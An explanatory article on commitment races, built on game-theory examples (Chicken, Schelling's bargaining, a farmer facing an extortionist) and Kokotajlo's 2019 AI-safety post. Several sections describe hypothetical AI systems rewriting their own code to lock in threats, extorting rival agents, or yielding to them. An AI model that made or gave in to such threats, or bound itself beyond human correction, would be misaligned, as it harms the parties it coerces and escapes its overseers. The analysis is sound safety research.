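# Commitment races and the meaning of "consequentialist" in AI alignment

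## What a commitment race is

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing to a course of action before it learns what the others have committed to. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since 2019 it has also been discussed in AI safety research, where some writers worry that advanced AI systems could get into such races with one another and do great damage.

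The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each can swerve or go straight, and each wants the other to be the one who swerves. Suppose they value the outcomes as follows, with the first driver's payoff written first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
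| **First driver goes straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Now the first driver, while the second watches, pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, so she can no longer swerve. The second driver can swerve and get 1, or go straight and get −10, so he swerves and she gets 5. Having fewer options made her better off. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash and get −10 each.

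### The terms, on this example

Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, meaning a step that fixes one's later behaviour even when that behaviour will be against one's interest. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes commitment as treating some options as "off the table". Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* sets out why this can look pointless. Committing to an option seems redundant if the option is the best one anyway, and irrational if it is not. In Chicken the puzzle is easy to resolve, because the missing wheel changes what the other driver does. If the other driver could not see that it was missing, throwing it out would gain the first driver nothing and would take away her means of avoiding a crash.

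A best response is the action that does best for an agent, given what the others do. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve (1 beats −10), and the best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight (5 beats 3). If a driver is unsure what the other will do, let *p* be the probability that the other goes straight. Going straight is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, and swerving is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Going straight is better as long as *p* is below 2/13, about 15 per cent. Seeing the other driver's steering wheel lying on the road raises *p* to 1, which makes swerving the best response.

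A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing course alone. John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability 2/13; each then averages about 2.7, and they crash a little over 2 per cent of the time. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could get 5 instead of 3 by going straight. The drivers do better than in the third equilibrium if they let a fair coin decide who goes straight. Each then gets 3 on average, and neither gains by disobeying the result. But they have to agree to toss the coin, and each would rather have the equilibrium in which the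 other swerves. Nash's concept doesn't determine which of those two equilibria occurs, but a commitment does.

Saying that you are committed is usually not enough to convince the other side. Suppose the first driver keeps her steering wheel and shouts that she will go straight unless the other driver swerves. If he goes straight anyway, her best response is to swerve, and he knows it. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on this difficulty. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he was interested in threats of acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, before or after the event. A threat is credible when the person receiving it has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the threatener has reason to bind herself to it if she expects it to work and can make the binding visible.

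Philosophers have two leading theories of how a single agent should evaluate its actions. Under causal decision theory, an agent rates each action by what it would bring about, and treats as fixed whatever the action cannot influence. A driver who cannot affect the other's choice therefore estimates the probability that the other will go straight, and goes straight if it is below 2/13. Under evidential decision theory, an agent rates each action by how well things are likely to go given that it takes the action, whether or not the action is the cause. The theories can recommend different actions if, for example, the other driver is an exact copy who reasons identically. Swerving is then strong evidence that the copy will swerve too, so the evidential driver compares 3 for both swerving with −10 for both going straight, and swerves. The causal driver still treats the copy's choice as fixed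 and may go straight. If the other driver's steering wheel is visibly missing, both kinds of driver swerve.

### The problem in three steps

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in August 2019 in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He described it in three steps. The first is that "consequentialists" can find themselves wanting to make commitments as soon as possible. He used the word narrowly, for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their present options; "narrow consequentialists" is less likely to mislead. Such an agent yields to a commitment it has learned of, as the second driver does, so committing first is an advantage.

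The second step is that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. An agent in a hurry commits while it still knows little about the world and the agents it will meet. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, keeping both commitments may ruin them both. A narrow consequentialist can recognize this risk, so it has a motive to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, which it will weigh against the motive to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* claims that the motive to commit early pushes it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

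Only the third step is about AI. Kokotajlo thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) and letting it modify itself may create the conditions for such a disaster, unless people think the problem through beforehand. He considered the objection that threats, submission to threats and damaging fights are rather rare among people today, so there is little reason to expect them to be common among machines. He replied partly that people do fight and threaten, especially under anarchy, and that the aim should be AI that does so less than they do. His main reply was that people are bad at binding themselves. He pointed out that even a fictional character, Inigo Montoya of *The Princess Bride*, could not commit his life to revenge on a whim, and did so only after his father was murdered. He also described a friend who, as a toddler,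 used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could safely ignore the threat because she could not have held her breath for long enough to harm herself.

Software that can edit itself might be able to bind itself to a threat. It could, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "just alter the code", and then carry out the threat as reliably as it does anything else. It might also find it easier to convince others that it is committed, because anyone able to inspect its code or predict its output could in principle check, whereas people have to guess at each other's resolve from reputation and demeanour. Kokotajlo added that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people and have less of a reputation to protect, which would make threats less risky for them.

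Being software does not by itself make an agent's commitments either firm or visible to others. An agent that can rewrite its code once can rewrite it again, unless the first edit also removes the wish or the ability to do so. A rival who reads the code needs some assurance that it is the code being run, and that no other copy will act in its place. The argument therefore supports the conditional claim that if AI systems can make edits they cannot undo, and can prove to others that they have made them, they will have a power to commit that people have never had. That power would have good uses as well. Schelling observed that the legal "right to be sued" is worth having because it lets a company make promises that others can rely on. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which major powers such as the United States and China agree in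 advance to share resources, and "AI-enabled self-commitment" helps enforce the deal.

### Schelling, the forums and the 2019 post

The idea that people can gain by limiting their own options is much older than AI safety, and its best-known statement is Schelling's. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. He then spent five years working on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953. The resulting 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where most later readers have found it.

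In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. He can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has no reason to give way. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, because at a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, she must take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Commitments that rest on contracts can often be bargained away like this, which is one reason an edit to an agent's own motives looks so much stronger.

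He went on to imagine a society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limit, whoever makes the first firm offer gets it accepted, because the other side can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that the two sides bargain by mail. An offer binds its author on signature, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, and may by then have signed an incompatible offer. In that case neither can retreat, so there is no sale. Later in the essay he stated the rule for a simple bargaining game as "Whoever can first commit himself wins", and added that if both commit by mistake, they lock themselves in stalemate.

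That is a commitment race, described without the name 63 years before Kokotajlo's post. Schelling also saw that people have a reason to hold back if they recognise that the other side may be committing at the same moment. And he did not think the cross-my-heart society resembled the real one. He remarked in a footnote that persons and nations had no simple and universal way to make commitments of this kind, and that the ways they had were mostly ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. He therefore saw the subject as mainly an empirical question of who can commit, by what means, and how sure they can be that the other side will notice. The 2019 post is in effect a worry that software could make Schelling's simplified model a fair description of reality. Economists still work on the messier human case. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024)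 takes from Schelling the premise that bargainers can commit because they lose something by conceding, and makes the strength of the commitment depend on what each side has demanded.

Schelling's ideas reached AI through online forums, above all LessWrong, where the "rationalist" community often discusses decision theory and AI. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a blogger's notes on Schelling's book, lists the value of committing oneself to seemingly irrational actions among the ideas this community already knew well. Kokotajlo first dated discussion of the commitment race problem to "at least 2016", then corrected the date to 2009. The early discussions, in which the decision theorist Wei Dai took part, were muddled, but they included a version of the worry in which agents compete to think as little as possible before they commit. They also included a possible way out: an agent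 that decides to think less may have to reckon with opponents who reason similarly and will therefore decide the same. Kokotajlo credited Dai and two other researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, with having described before him the form of the problem that arises when agents can predict each other's reasoning.

Kokotajlo made modest claims in his post, which opens with the warning "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and offers arguments and anecdotes but no formal model. In its conclusion he wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one, though he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than giving AI the right values. He later grew more confident, writing in one note that the post had so far stood the test of time and in another, from September 2020, that the subject was among the most important things to be thinking about. Others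 have disagreed; a forum post from April 2025 is titled "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The first step of Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the word "consequentialists". He called his definition of it "somewhat fuzzy" and left a more precise one for another day.

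## What "consequentialist" means here

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo defines consequentialists as agents that choose by expected consequences alone. He means that they don't care about historical facts, such as whether they face their current options because of somebody's past malice. He wanted to avoid trivial definitions that make everyone a consequentialist by counting "obeying the moral law" as a consequence.

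The definition depends heavily on the remark in brackets. Suppose a woman keeps a promise even though doing so harms her greatly. If "the promise is kept" counts as a consequence, she is pursuing good consequences like anyone else, and so is a soldier who dies rather than surrender. The word "consequentialist" then rules out no behaviour. Kokotajlo needed a word for agents that respond to threats in a particular way, so he had to exclude consequences of this kind. He didn't explain how to decide which ones to exclude, and this is the main reason the definition is fuzzy, as he himself called it.

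His example is malice, but an agent that ignores how its options arose will also ignore kindness. If a stranger pulls it out of a river and then asks for help with his bags, the agent will help only if doing so will bring about something it wants.

### A more exact version

The version below is a reconstruction, not Kokotajlo's own wording. Call everything that has happened up to the moment of choice the history, *h*. Let *A*(*h*) be the set of options the agent then has, and let *P*(*x* | *a*, *h*) be the probability it gives to receiving payoff *x* if it takes option *a*. Fix the payoffs beforehand in terms of what the agent is after (money, say), with no mention of how its options came about. A narrow consequentialist then meets two conditions:

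- After any history, it takes an option with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of each *x* multiplied by *P*(*x* | *a*, *h*).
- If two histories *h* and *h*′ leave it the same options, and *P*(*x* | *a*, *h*) = *P*(*x* | *a*, *h*′) for every option and every payoff, it makes the same choice after both.

Given fixed payoffs, an agent that maximises automatically satisfies the second condition, except when options tie. The condition is still worth stating separately because it is the part that matters for commitment races. It is not sufficient on its own, since an agent that always takes the alphabetically first option also ignores history, and nobody would call that agent a consequentialist.

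Suppose a landslide blocks the road to a farm, and the farmer can either pay a crew 6 to clear it or leave it and lose 10. In a second case, a man has blocked the road instead, and he asks for 6 to unblock it. He will certainly keep his word, the farmer will never meet him again, and nobody else will hear of it. In both cases she ends up 6 poorer if she pays and 10 poorer if she doesn't, so if she is a narrow consequentialist, she pays in both.

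Someone else might mind giving in to an extortionist as much as losing a further *k*. She then compares a loss of 6 + *k* with a loss of 10, and refuses when *k* is more than 4. On the day, refusing leaves her 4 worse off in money than the narrow consequentialist.

The two blockages differ in one respect that bears on her interests. Her disposition to pay is part of the reason the man blocked the road, but it played no part in the landslide. If blocking the road costs him 1, he gains a net 5 when she pays and loses 1 when she refuses, so blocking it is worthwhile to him only if he thinks the chance that she will pay is above one in six. A narrow consequentialist may understand this, but it makes no difference to her choice, because the man has already blocked the road and nothing she does now can change that decision.

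Two different kinds of agent would pay the crew and refuse the man. One objects to rewarding extortion. The other, the updateless agent discussed in a later section, cares only about money but follows the rule it would have done best to adopt before anyone blocked the road. Both agents violate the second condition. A narrow consequentialist differs from them because it compares only the options in front of it and treats whatever led up to them as settled. Concern for consequences isn't enough to distinguish it, since the updateless agent has the same concern.

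### The same idea in decision theory

Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have argued about a principle closely related to this definition, also called "consequentialism". They usually work with decision trees, diagrams in which some branching points are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a consequence. The economist Peter Hammond made the principle prominent by using it in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) to defend expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, in which agents weight the value of each outcome by its probability.

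Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) examines Hammond's principle in the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*. On McClennen's account, Hammond holds that people should value acts by their consequences, and that if two decision trees offer equivalent consequences, behaviour in them should be equivalent, whatever their shapes. McClennen thought this came close to a set of four conditions of his own, one of which he called separability.

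Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, define separability exactly. At any choice point in a decision tree, the agent must choose as it would if the part of the tree that can still be reached had been the entire problem from the start. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use "consequentialism" for nearly the same principle, that a choice depends only on what could occur later. This is very close to the second condition of the reconstruction. The trees for the landslide and the extortion are identical from the blocked road onward if their end points are labeled with amounts of money.

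The argument among decision theorists was about luck, though, rather than wrongdoing. Machina, the best-known opponent of separability in that argument, made his case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). His point can be illustrated with the sums of money that Cubitt and colleagues used in their experiment. Suppose someone prefers £8 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £14, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £14 to a 25 per cent chance of £8. Experimenters have often found this pattern, but it violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of prospects is the first with each chance of winning cut to a quarter.

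Now suppose this person first faces a draw that she has a 25 per cent chance of surviving. If she survives, she chooses between £8 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. Separability requires her to take the £8, as she would if there had been no draw. But before the draw, she prefers the plan to gamble, which gives her a 20 per cent chance of £14, to the plan to take the £8, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of £8. Machina's agent sticks to her plan and gambles, because she considers the whole tree, including the risk she has already run.

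Cubitt and colleagues tested whether people do this. Each subject made a single choice for real money. Some chose straight away between £8 and the 80 per cent chance of £14. Others first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would have left them with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of eight squares while avoiding a single losing one, also a one-in-four chance of surviving. If past risks mattered, the survivors should have chosen differently from the people who had faced none, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. This supports separability when the history is a matter of chance. It is weak evidence about people whose options someone else has spoiled on purpose, since no subject had a grievance against anybody.

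The largest difference between Hammond and Kokotajlo is what they allow to count as a consequence. According to Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Hammond argued that consequences should contain everything the decision maker might care about. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome just as broadly. This suits their purposes, because they want to know whether a person's preferences are consistent, whatever those preferences are about. But it lets the farmer distinguish "6 poorer" from "6 poorer and extorted", and so refuse the man while paying the crew without violating Hammond's principle. Kokotajlo's remark in brackets is meant to rule out that distinction.

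Whether a preference is consequentialist depends on what is on the list of consequences, as an example from Perea shows. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave. You would slam the door if you thought that she would have started shouting had you stayed, and otherwise you would leave quietly. Her shouting never happens, so if the list includes only what actually happens, your preferences are not consequentialist. If it also includes what Barbara would have done, they are. Perea therefore defines consequentialism relative to a stated list, which he calls a consequence structure. A player is consequentialist relative to the list if, when ranking two strategies, the player considers only the probabilities that each gives to the items on it.

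The reconstruction needs a list too, and for Kokotajlo's purposes it has to be shorter than the one game theorists normally use. They usually identify a consequence with the complete sequence of moves in the game. The man's act of blocking the road is one of those moves, so it would be part of the consequence, and the extortion would automatically differ from the landslide.

The decision theorists' trees also assign chance events fixed probabilities, which don't depend on what the agent would do afterward. In the extortion case, the probability that the farmer finds the road blocked depends on what the man expects her to do if she does. An argument for separability that works in a game against nature may therefore fail in a game against an extortionist.

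Decision theorists have mostly used separability to show that other kinds of agent can be exploited. In Gustafsson's opening example, a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his original contract and is $60 poorer. Philosophers use such examples to argue against violating the axioms of expected utility theory. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* credits McClennen with noticing that these arguments assume separability, and with questioning that assumption. The farmer who pays the extortionist has consistent preferences. She loses because somebody else has changed her options. Gustafsson's test is whether an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and by the time the farmer chooses, she can't keep the road open for free. So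 narrow consequentialists can pass every test of this kind and still be easy to extort.

Bradley and Stefánsson also distinguish myopic agents, who take whatever looks best at each moment, from sophisticated ones, who predict their own later choices and plan around them. Kokotajlo's definition covers both. A myopic farmer pays when the man asks, but she doesn't foresee this, so she has no motive to bind herself beforehand. Only a sophisticated narrow consequentialist can predict that it will give in and hurry to bind itself before that happens.

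### Two other uses of the word

In ethics, consequentialism is the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The best-known form is utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally. Hammond linked the two in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), and Mongin (2019) questioned him about both in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*. Kokotajlo's definition is about how an agent chooses, not what makes its acts right. An AI system that wanted only to fill warehouses with paperclips could be a perfect narrow consequentialist with no ethics at all. A utilitarian might think the world goes best if people grow up unable to give in to extortion, and might raise her children that way.

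AI alignment researchers often use "consequentialist" to describe an ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, calls a system consequentialist if it can work out what different actions would lead to and then choose the ones that lead to outcomes it prefers. A chess program does this within chess. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, emphasizes that a consequentialist has preferences over future states of the world, as opposed to preferences about its own conduct or how things happen.

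Byrnes's sense is easy to confuse with Kokotajlo's. An agent that cares only about future states can still refuse the extortionist if it reasons that agents with a rule of refusing meet fewer extortionists. Yudkowsky reasons in roughly this way about unfair offers. Kokotajlo told him that such reasoning was nonconsequentialist by Kokotajlo's own narrower definition, but they were not disagreeing about whether the reasoning was good.

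| Use of the word | What it is about | The landslide and the extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's narrow sense | Choosing among present options by expected payoff, whatever their history | Pays in both cases |
| Hammond's principle | Choosing by consequences, which include anything the agent cares about | May refuse the extortionist, if it counts being extorted as part of the outcome |
| The ethical doctrine | What makes an act right | Depends on all the effects, such as whether payment encourages more extortion |
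| The alignment sense | Finding actions that lead to the outcomes one wants | May refuse the extortionist, if it chooses by rules and not case by case |

The table also shows that a system can be consequentialist in the alignment sense, and very good at it, without meeting Kokotajlo's definition. So he is not claiming that every capable, goal-directed AI system must get into commitment races.

### History as evidence, and reputation

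Real extortionists cheat and come back for more. Suppose the farmer thinks the man will unblock the road with probability *c* if she pays him. Paying then costs her 6 plus an expected 10(1 − *c*), which is less than the 10 she loses if the road stays blocked only when *c* is above 0.6. If she trusts him less than that, she keeps her money, though she would pay a reliable crew to clear the road after a landslide. She treats the two cases differently but is still a narrow consequentialist, because she uses the history as evidence about what will happen next. The second condition doesn't apply, because the probabilities differ between the two cases.

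The same is true of repeated demands. Suppose each payment brings another demand for 6 with probability *r*, while a refusal ends the matter at a cost of 10. A farmer who always pays expects to spend a total of 6/(1 − *r*), so paying is worthwhile only if *r* is below 0.4. Suppose also that each time the crew clears the landslide, it loosens the slope and sets off another slide with the same probability *r*. A narrow consequentialist will again do the same in both cases, but somebody who objects to extortion as such may treat them differently.

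It is therefore hard to tell from behaviour alone who is a narrow consequentialist, because cases with different pasts nearly always have different futures. Cubitt and colleagues raise this problem with a study of the television game show *Deal or No Deal*, which found that contestants took different risks depending on how lucky they had been earlier. The data did not include contestants who faced essentially the same choice after different histories, so the difference may have been due to the choices they faced rather than to their histories.

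Reputation is another way the past can affect the future, and Kokotajlo allowed for it from the start. In his example, even a consequentialist won't hand its lunch money to a school bully if it thinks that will invite much more bullying. Suppose paying the man in front of the neighbours would cost the farmer a further *R* in later demands. She refuses if *R* is above 4. She then behaves just like someone who refuses on principle, but she would pay if the man found her alone. Kokotajlo thought that reputation decides most everyday cases because their stakes are low. He worried about cases where the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, for the agent to give in anyway.

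### Fairness for its own sake

Evidence and reputation don't require changing the definition, but fairness is harder to accommodate. In a later discussion of the post, Kokotajlo remarked that even consequentialists might assign intrinsic value to justice and fairness. If those values include a strong dislike of letting extortionists profit, the farmer's *k* is above 4 and she refuses. She would then be a consequentialist who doesn't yield, and the 2019 argument depends on consequentialists yielding. Applied without limits, the remark would also make "obeying the moral law" count as a consequence again.

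A consequentialist can care about some kinds of fairness. For example, she may want wealth to end up evenly spread, which is a preference about results. If the crew and the extortionist are equally rich and each would end up with the same 6, that preference gives her no reason to treat them differently.

People can also care about whether an outcome came about fairly. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which someone must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose, because a toss gives each of them a chance. Suppose she tosses and Bobbie wins. Before she hands the good over, she has the same options as before. She can give it to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin. If she preferred tossing the first time, and her list of consequences doesn't include past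 chances, then she should prefer to toss again now, and again after the next toss. In practice she gives it to Bobbie because Robbie has already had his chance, which is a fact about the past.

Bradley and Stefánsson say she can be described either by writing the chances into the outcomes or by giving up the principle that only outcomes matter. They do not need to decide between these for their purposes, but they do argue that it can be rational to value chances in ways that break the consequentialist principle. Such concerns are common. In the experiment behind *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was for subjects to choose equal chances beforehand and then, once part of the uncertainty had gone, to switch to what was fair from that point on. To check whether the subjects were consequentialists who kept changing their minds, the experimenters looked at whether people wanted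 to bind themselves in advance and how they planned for each contingency. The results strongly favoured the view that the subjects were consistent and not consequentialists.

Kokotajlo's definition does require this choice, and the remark in brackets determines the answer. The list of payoffs can include the fairness of results, but it must exclude fairness that depends on how the present options arose. Otherwise the landslide and the extortion are no longer comparable, and "consequentialist" again covers everyone. With that restriction the definition works, but only relative to a list that someone has to write down first. An agent that refuses to let extortionists profit is then not a narrow consequentialist, however carefully it calculates everything else.

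The boundary is still blurred in places, because past events can have lasting effects. Suppose the farmer refuses only because paying would leave her feeling humiliated for months, and she would give 5 to avoid that. The feeling lies in the future, so it can go on the list, and by the definition she is a narrow consequentialist who counts humiliation among the consequences of paying. We could test this by offering her a free pill that prevents the humiliation. If the feeling was her only reason, she would take the pill and pay the 6, but if she objects to the payment itself, the pill would not change her decision.

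Most people, and perhaps most machines, will give history some weight, but not unlimited weight. If the man can ask for any sum *d*, the farmer pays as long as *d* + *k* is less than 10, so he can get almost 10 from her when *k* is 0 and almost 8 when it is 2. He can get nothing only when *k* reaches 10. Kokotajlo's definition describes the extreme case where *k* is 0 and the man can take nearly everything the road is worth to her.

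## Why a narrow consequentialist threatens, yields and commits early

Anyone who knows that the farmer gives history no weight can predict, before going near her road, that she will pay. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo called agents like her both "cowards" and "bullies", because they yield to threats and also make them when they expect the victim to yield without retaliating. If such agents all know this about one another, each has a reason to commit before the others do. Each also has a reason to avoid learning too soon what the others have done, because it will yield to any commitment it learns of.

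### Threats between agents that yield

Suppose the man hasn't yet blocked the farmer's road but threatens to unless she pays him 6, and that blocking it would cost him 1. If he is also a narrow consequentialist, his threat is as empty as the first driver's shouting, so he must first visibly commit to carrying it out. If she pays with probability *y*, the threat is worth 6*y* − (1 − *y*) to him, which is positive when *y* is above one in seven.

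The man can do this by removing the option of going home if she refuses, or by changing his motives so that he no longer wants to. If he changes his motives, he is no longer a narrow consequentialist about this road, but narrow consequentialist reasoning led him to make the change.

The farmer can also commit first. If she visibly binds herself never to pay, and does so before he binds himself to block the road, he can only lose 1 by making the threat, so he doesn't make it. If she binds herself after he does, he blocks the road and she loses 10. So an agent that only wants to be left alone has the same reason to hurry as one that wants to extort. Kokotajlo later said that he had phrased the original post to cover both. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit had described agents who always fulfil their threats and others who always ignore threats.

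People don't reliably yield, even to explicit threats. Kokotajlo mentions a board game in which his friend Lukas told him, roughly, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." Kokotajlo didn't comply, but he risked only losing a game.

Reputation can stop an agent from yielding, as it does with the school bully. But Kokotajlo claimed that whoever commits first can do much better even when the same agents meet repeatedly and their reputations matter a good deal. He cited the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them, because the players can punish anyone who departs from the pattern.

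In Chicken, a driver can always get at least 1 by swerving, and the other can hold her to that by always going straight. If they play repeatedly, they might take turns and average 3 each. They might instead settle into a pattern where she goes straight and he swerves in 39 of every 40 rounds, and they swap roles in the other, which gives her an average of 4.9 and him 1.1. He would prefer a different pattern, but as long as he expects her to keep to this one, he only loses by departing from it.

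When a reader asked how the theorem supported his claim, Kokotajlo conceded that he hadn't meant that it proved anything, but offered an intuition. If both players start out expecting one of them to punish the other forever for any departure from her preferred arrangement, she gets that arrangement. Committing early and credibly is one way to create that expectation. This is plausible, but the theorem shows only that lopsided results are possible in repeated play. Taking turns is possible too, and the theorem doesn't determine which pattern the players will reach.

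Agents that can read each other's code don't need repetition to make many agreements possible. Fortnow (2008) describes a 2004 model by Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that has access to the other player's program. Almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself can then be an equilibrium of a game played only once. But the players still have to end up with one of these equilibria.

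Another reader argued that bargaining position matters little compared with raw power. An agent can't extract more with a threat than the harm it threatens, just as the man can't get more than 10 from the farmer. An agent that can do its rival little harm therefore gains little by threatening it, while one that can do enormous harm is probably strong enough not to need the rival's cooperation. The reader concluded that threats matter only between agents of similar strength or when destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both conditions unlikely.

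Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is very useful and perhaps more desirable than bargaining power, and that such bargaining may not matter much on Earth if one AI system gets far enough ahead of everyone else. But agents may still commit for smaller gains, and they will still be under pressure to do it early. The reader's second condition is also easier to meet than the objection assumes, because destroying something can take much less effort than building it.

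### The incentive in numbers

Kokotajlo's post contains no calculation, but we can do one with the Chicken payoffs given earlier. Suppose each driver has one chance to throw out the steering wheel before looking at the other car. A driver who keeps the wheel then looks, and swerves if the other's wheel is gone. If both drivers still have their wheels, they toss a coin to decide who goes straight, and each gets 3 on average. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver has thrown out the wheel.

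- Committing blind is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*.
- Waiting is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*.

These are the same expressions as for going straight and swerving, so committing is better when *q* is below 2/13, about 15 per cent. A commitment can determine who swerves if only one driver can make it, but if both can, they are playing the same game of Chicken at an earlier stage, over who commits.

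There are equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, but two drivers who are alike have no way of telling which of them should do which. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits with probability 2/13:

| What happens | How often | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 71.6% | 3 each, on average |
| One commits | 26.0% | 5 and 1 |
| Both commit | 2.4% | −10 each |

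Each driver averages 2.69, compared with 3 from tossing the coin. The power to commit has left both worse off, even though neither miscalculated.

Game theorists call a game in which one player commits before the other moves a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competing firms this way in 1934. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before moving. The calculation above also assumes that throwing out the wheel does not itself lower a driver's payoff, that the drivers know each other's payoffs, and that neither can see what the other has done before deciding whether to commit.

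Narrow consequentialists race to commit mainly because they expect the other agents to yield. Suppose a fraction *u* of the drivers who wait go straight anyway when they see that the other driver's wheel is missing. Even if nobody else commits, committing is worth 5 − 15*u*, compared with 3 for waiting, so committing is better only when *u* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. A driver who expects a larger fraction to go straight should keep her wheel.

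Being the only player who can commit is an advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites von Stengel and Zamir's 2010 result that, in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any equilibrium of the game where both players move at once. Committing to a mixed strategy means fixing the probability of each action. In Chicken, the leader gets 5, while the equilibria without commitment give her 5, 2.69 or 1.

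But the theorem applies to a game that already has a leader. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the same work for the claim that the power to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. It also warns that several parties may make incompatible commitments, and cites Kokotajlo's post on the possible consequences. It adds that others can adapt to and exploit an agent that commits to an inflexible cooperative course, so moving first is not enough if the agent commits to the wrong thing.

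### Committing before knowing enough

In this model, a driver who waits learns only whether the other has committed. Real agents also learn many other things, and a commitment stops them from acting on what they learn later. One early reply to Kokotajlo was that this is a very large disadvantage. People are reluctant to swear oaths even though they can break them at some loss of reputation, so an agent that can really bind itself should be far more hesitant.

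Let *f* be what a driver expects to lose by giving up the freedom to act on what she learns later. Committing is then worth 5 − 15*q* − *f*, so it is the better choice only when *q* is below (2 − *f*)/13. If *f* is 2 or more, nobody commits and there is no race. If *f* is 1, committing is better when *q* is below 1/13, about 8 per cent.

If one driver commits and the other swerves, they get 6 − *f* between them, whereas tossing the coin would give them 6. So whenever *f* is above 0, they would do better to agree that nobody commits, but each is still tempted to commit as long as *f* is below 2. Kokotajlo answered the objection in much the same way, saying that individuals gain by committing sooner than they would all choose if they could coordinate.

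So the value of keeping options open can prevent a race only if it is large compared with the prize. An agent that has thought little may also underestimate *f*, since *f* is the loss from mistakes it hasn't yet thought of. It could write exceptions into its commitment (discussed in the next section), but it would have to think of those too.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Suppose Ann moves first and can take 4, leaving Bob 1. If she passes, Bob can take 8 and leave her 2. If he passes, she can take 16 and leave him 4. If she passes again, he can take 32 and leave her 8. If he also passes, the game ends with 64 for her and 16 for him.

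Bob would take on the last turn, because 32 is more than 16. Ann foresees this, so on the turn before she would take 16 rather than wait for 8. Bob foresees that and would take 8 on his first turn, so Ann takes 4 at the start and Bob gets 1. Both would have done better after even two passes.

The growing pot corresponds to what agents gain by learning about the world and one another before they commit. Taking corresponds to committing early to get a larger share of a smaller pot. The game understates the danger of committing early, because Ann and Bob alternate and see each other's moves, so they can never both take at once. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can destroy the pot.

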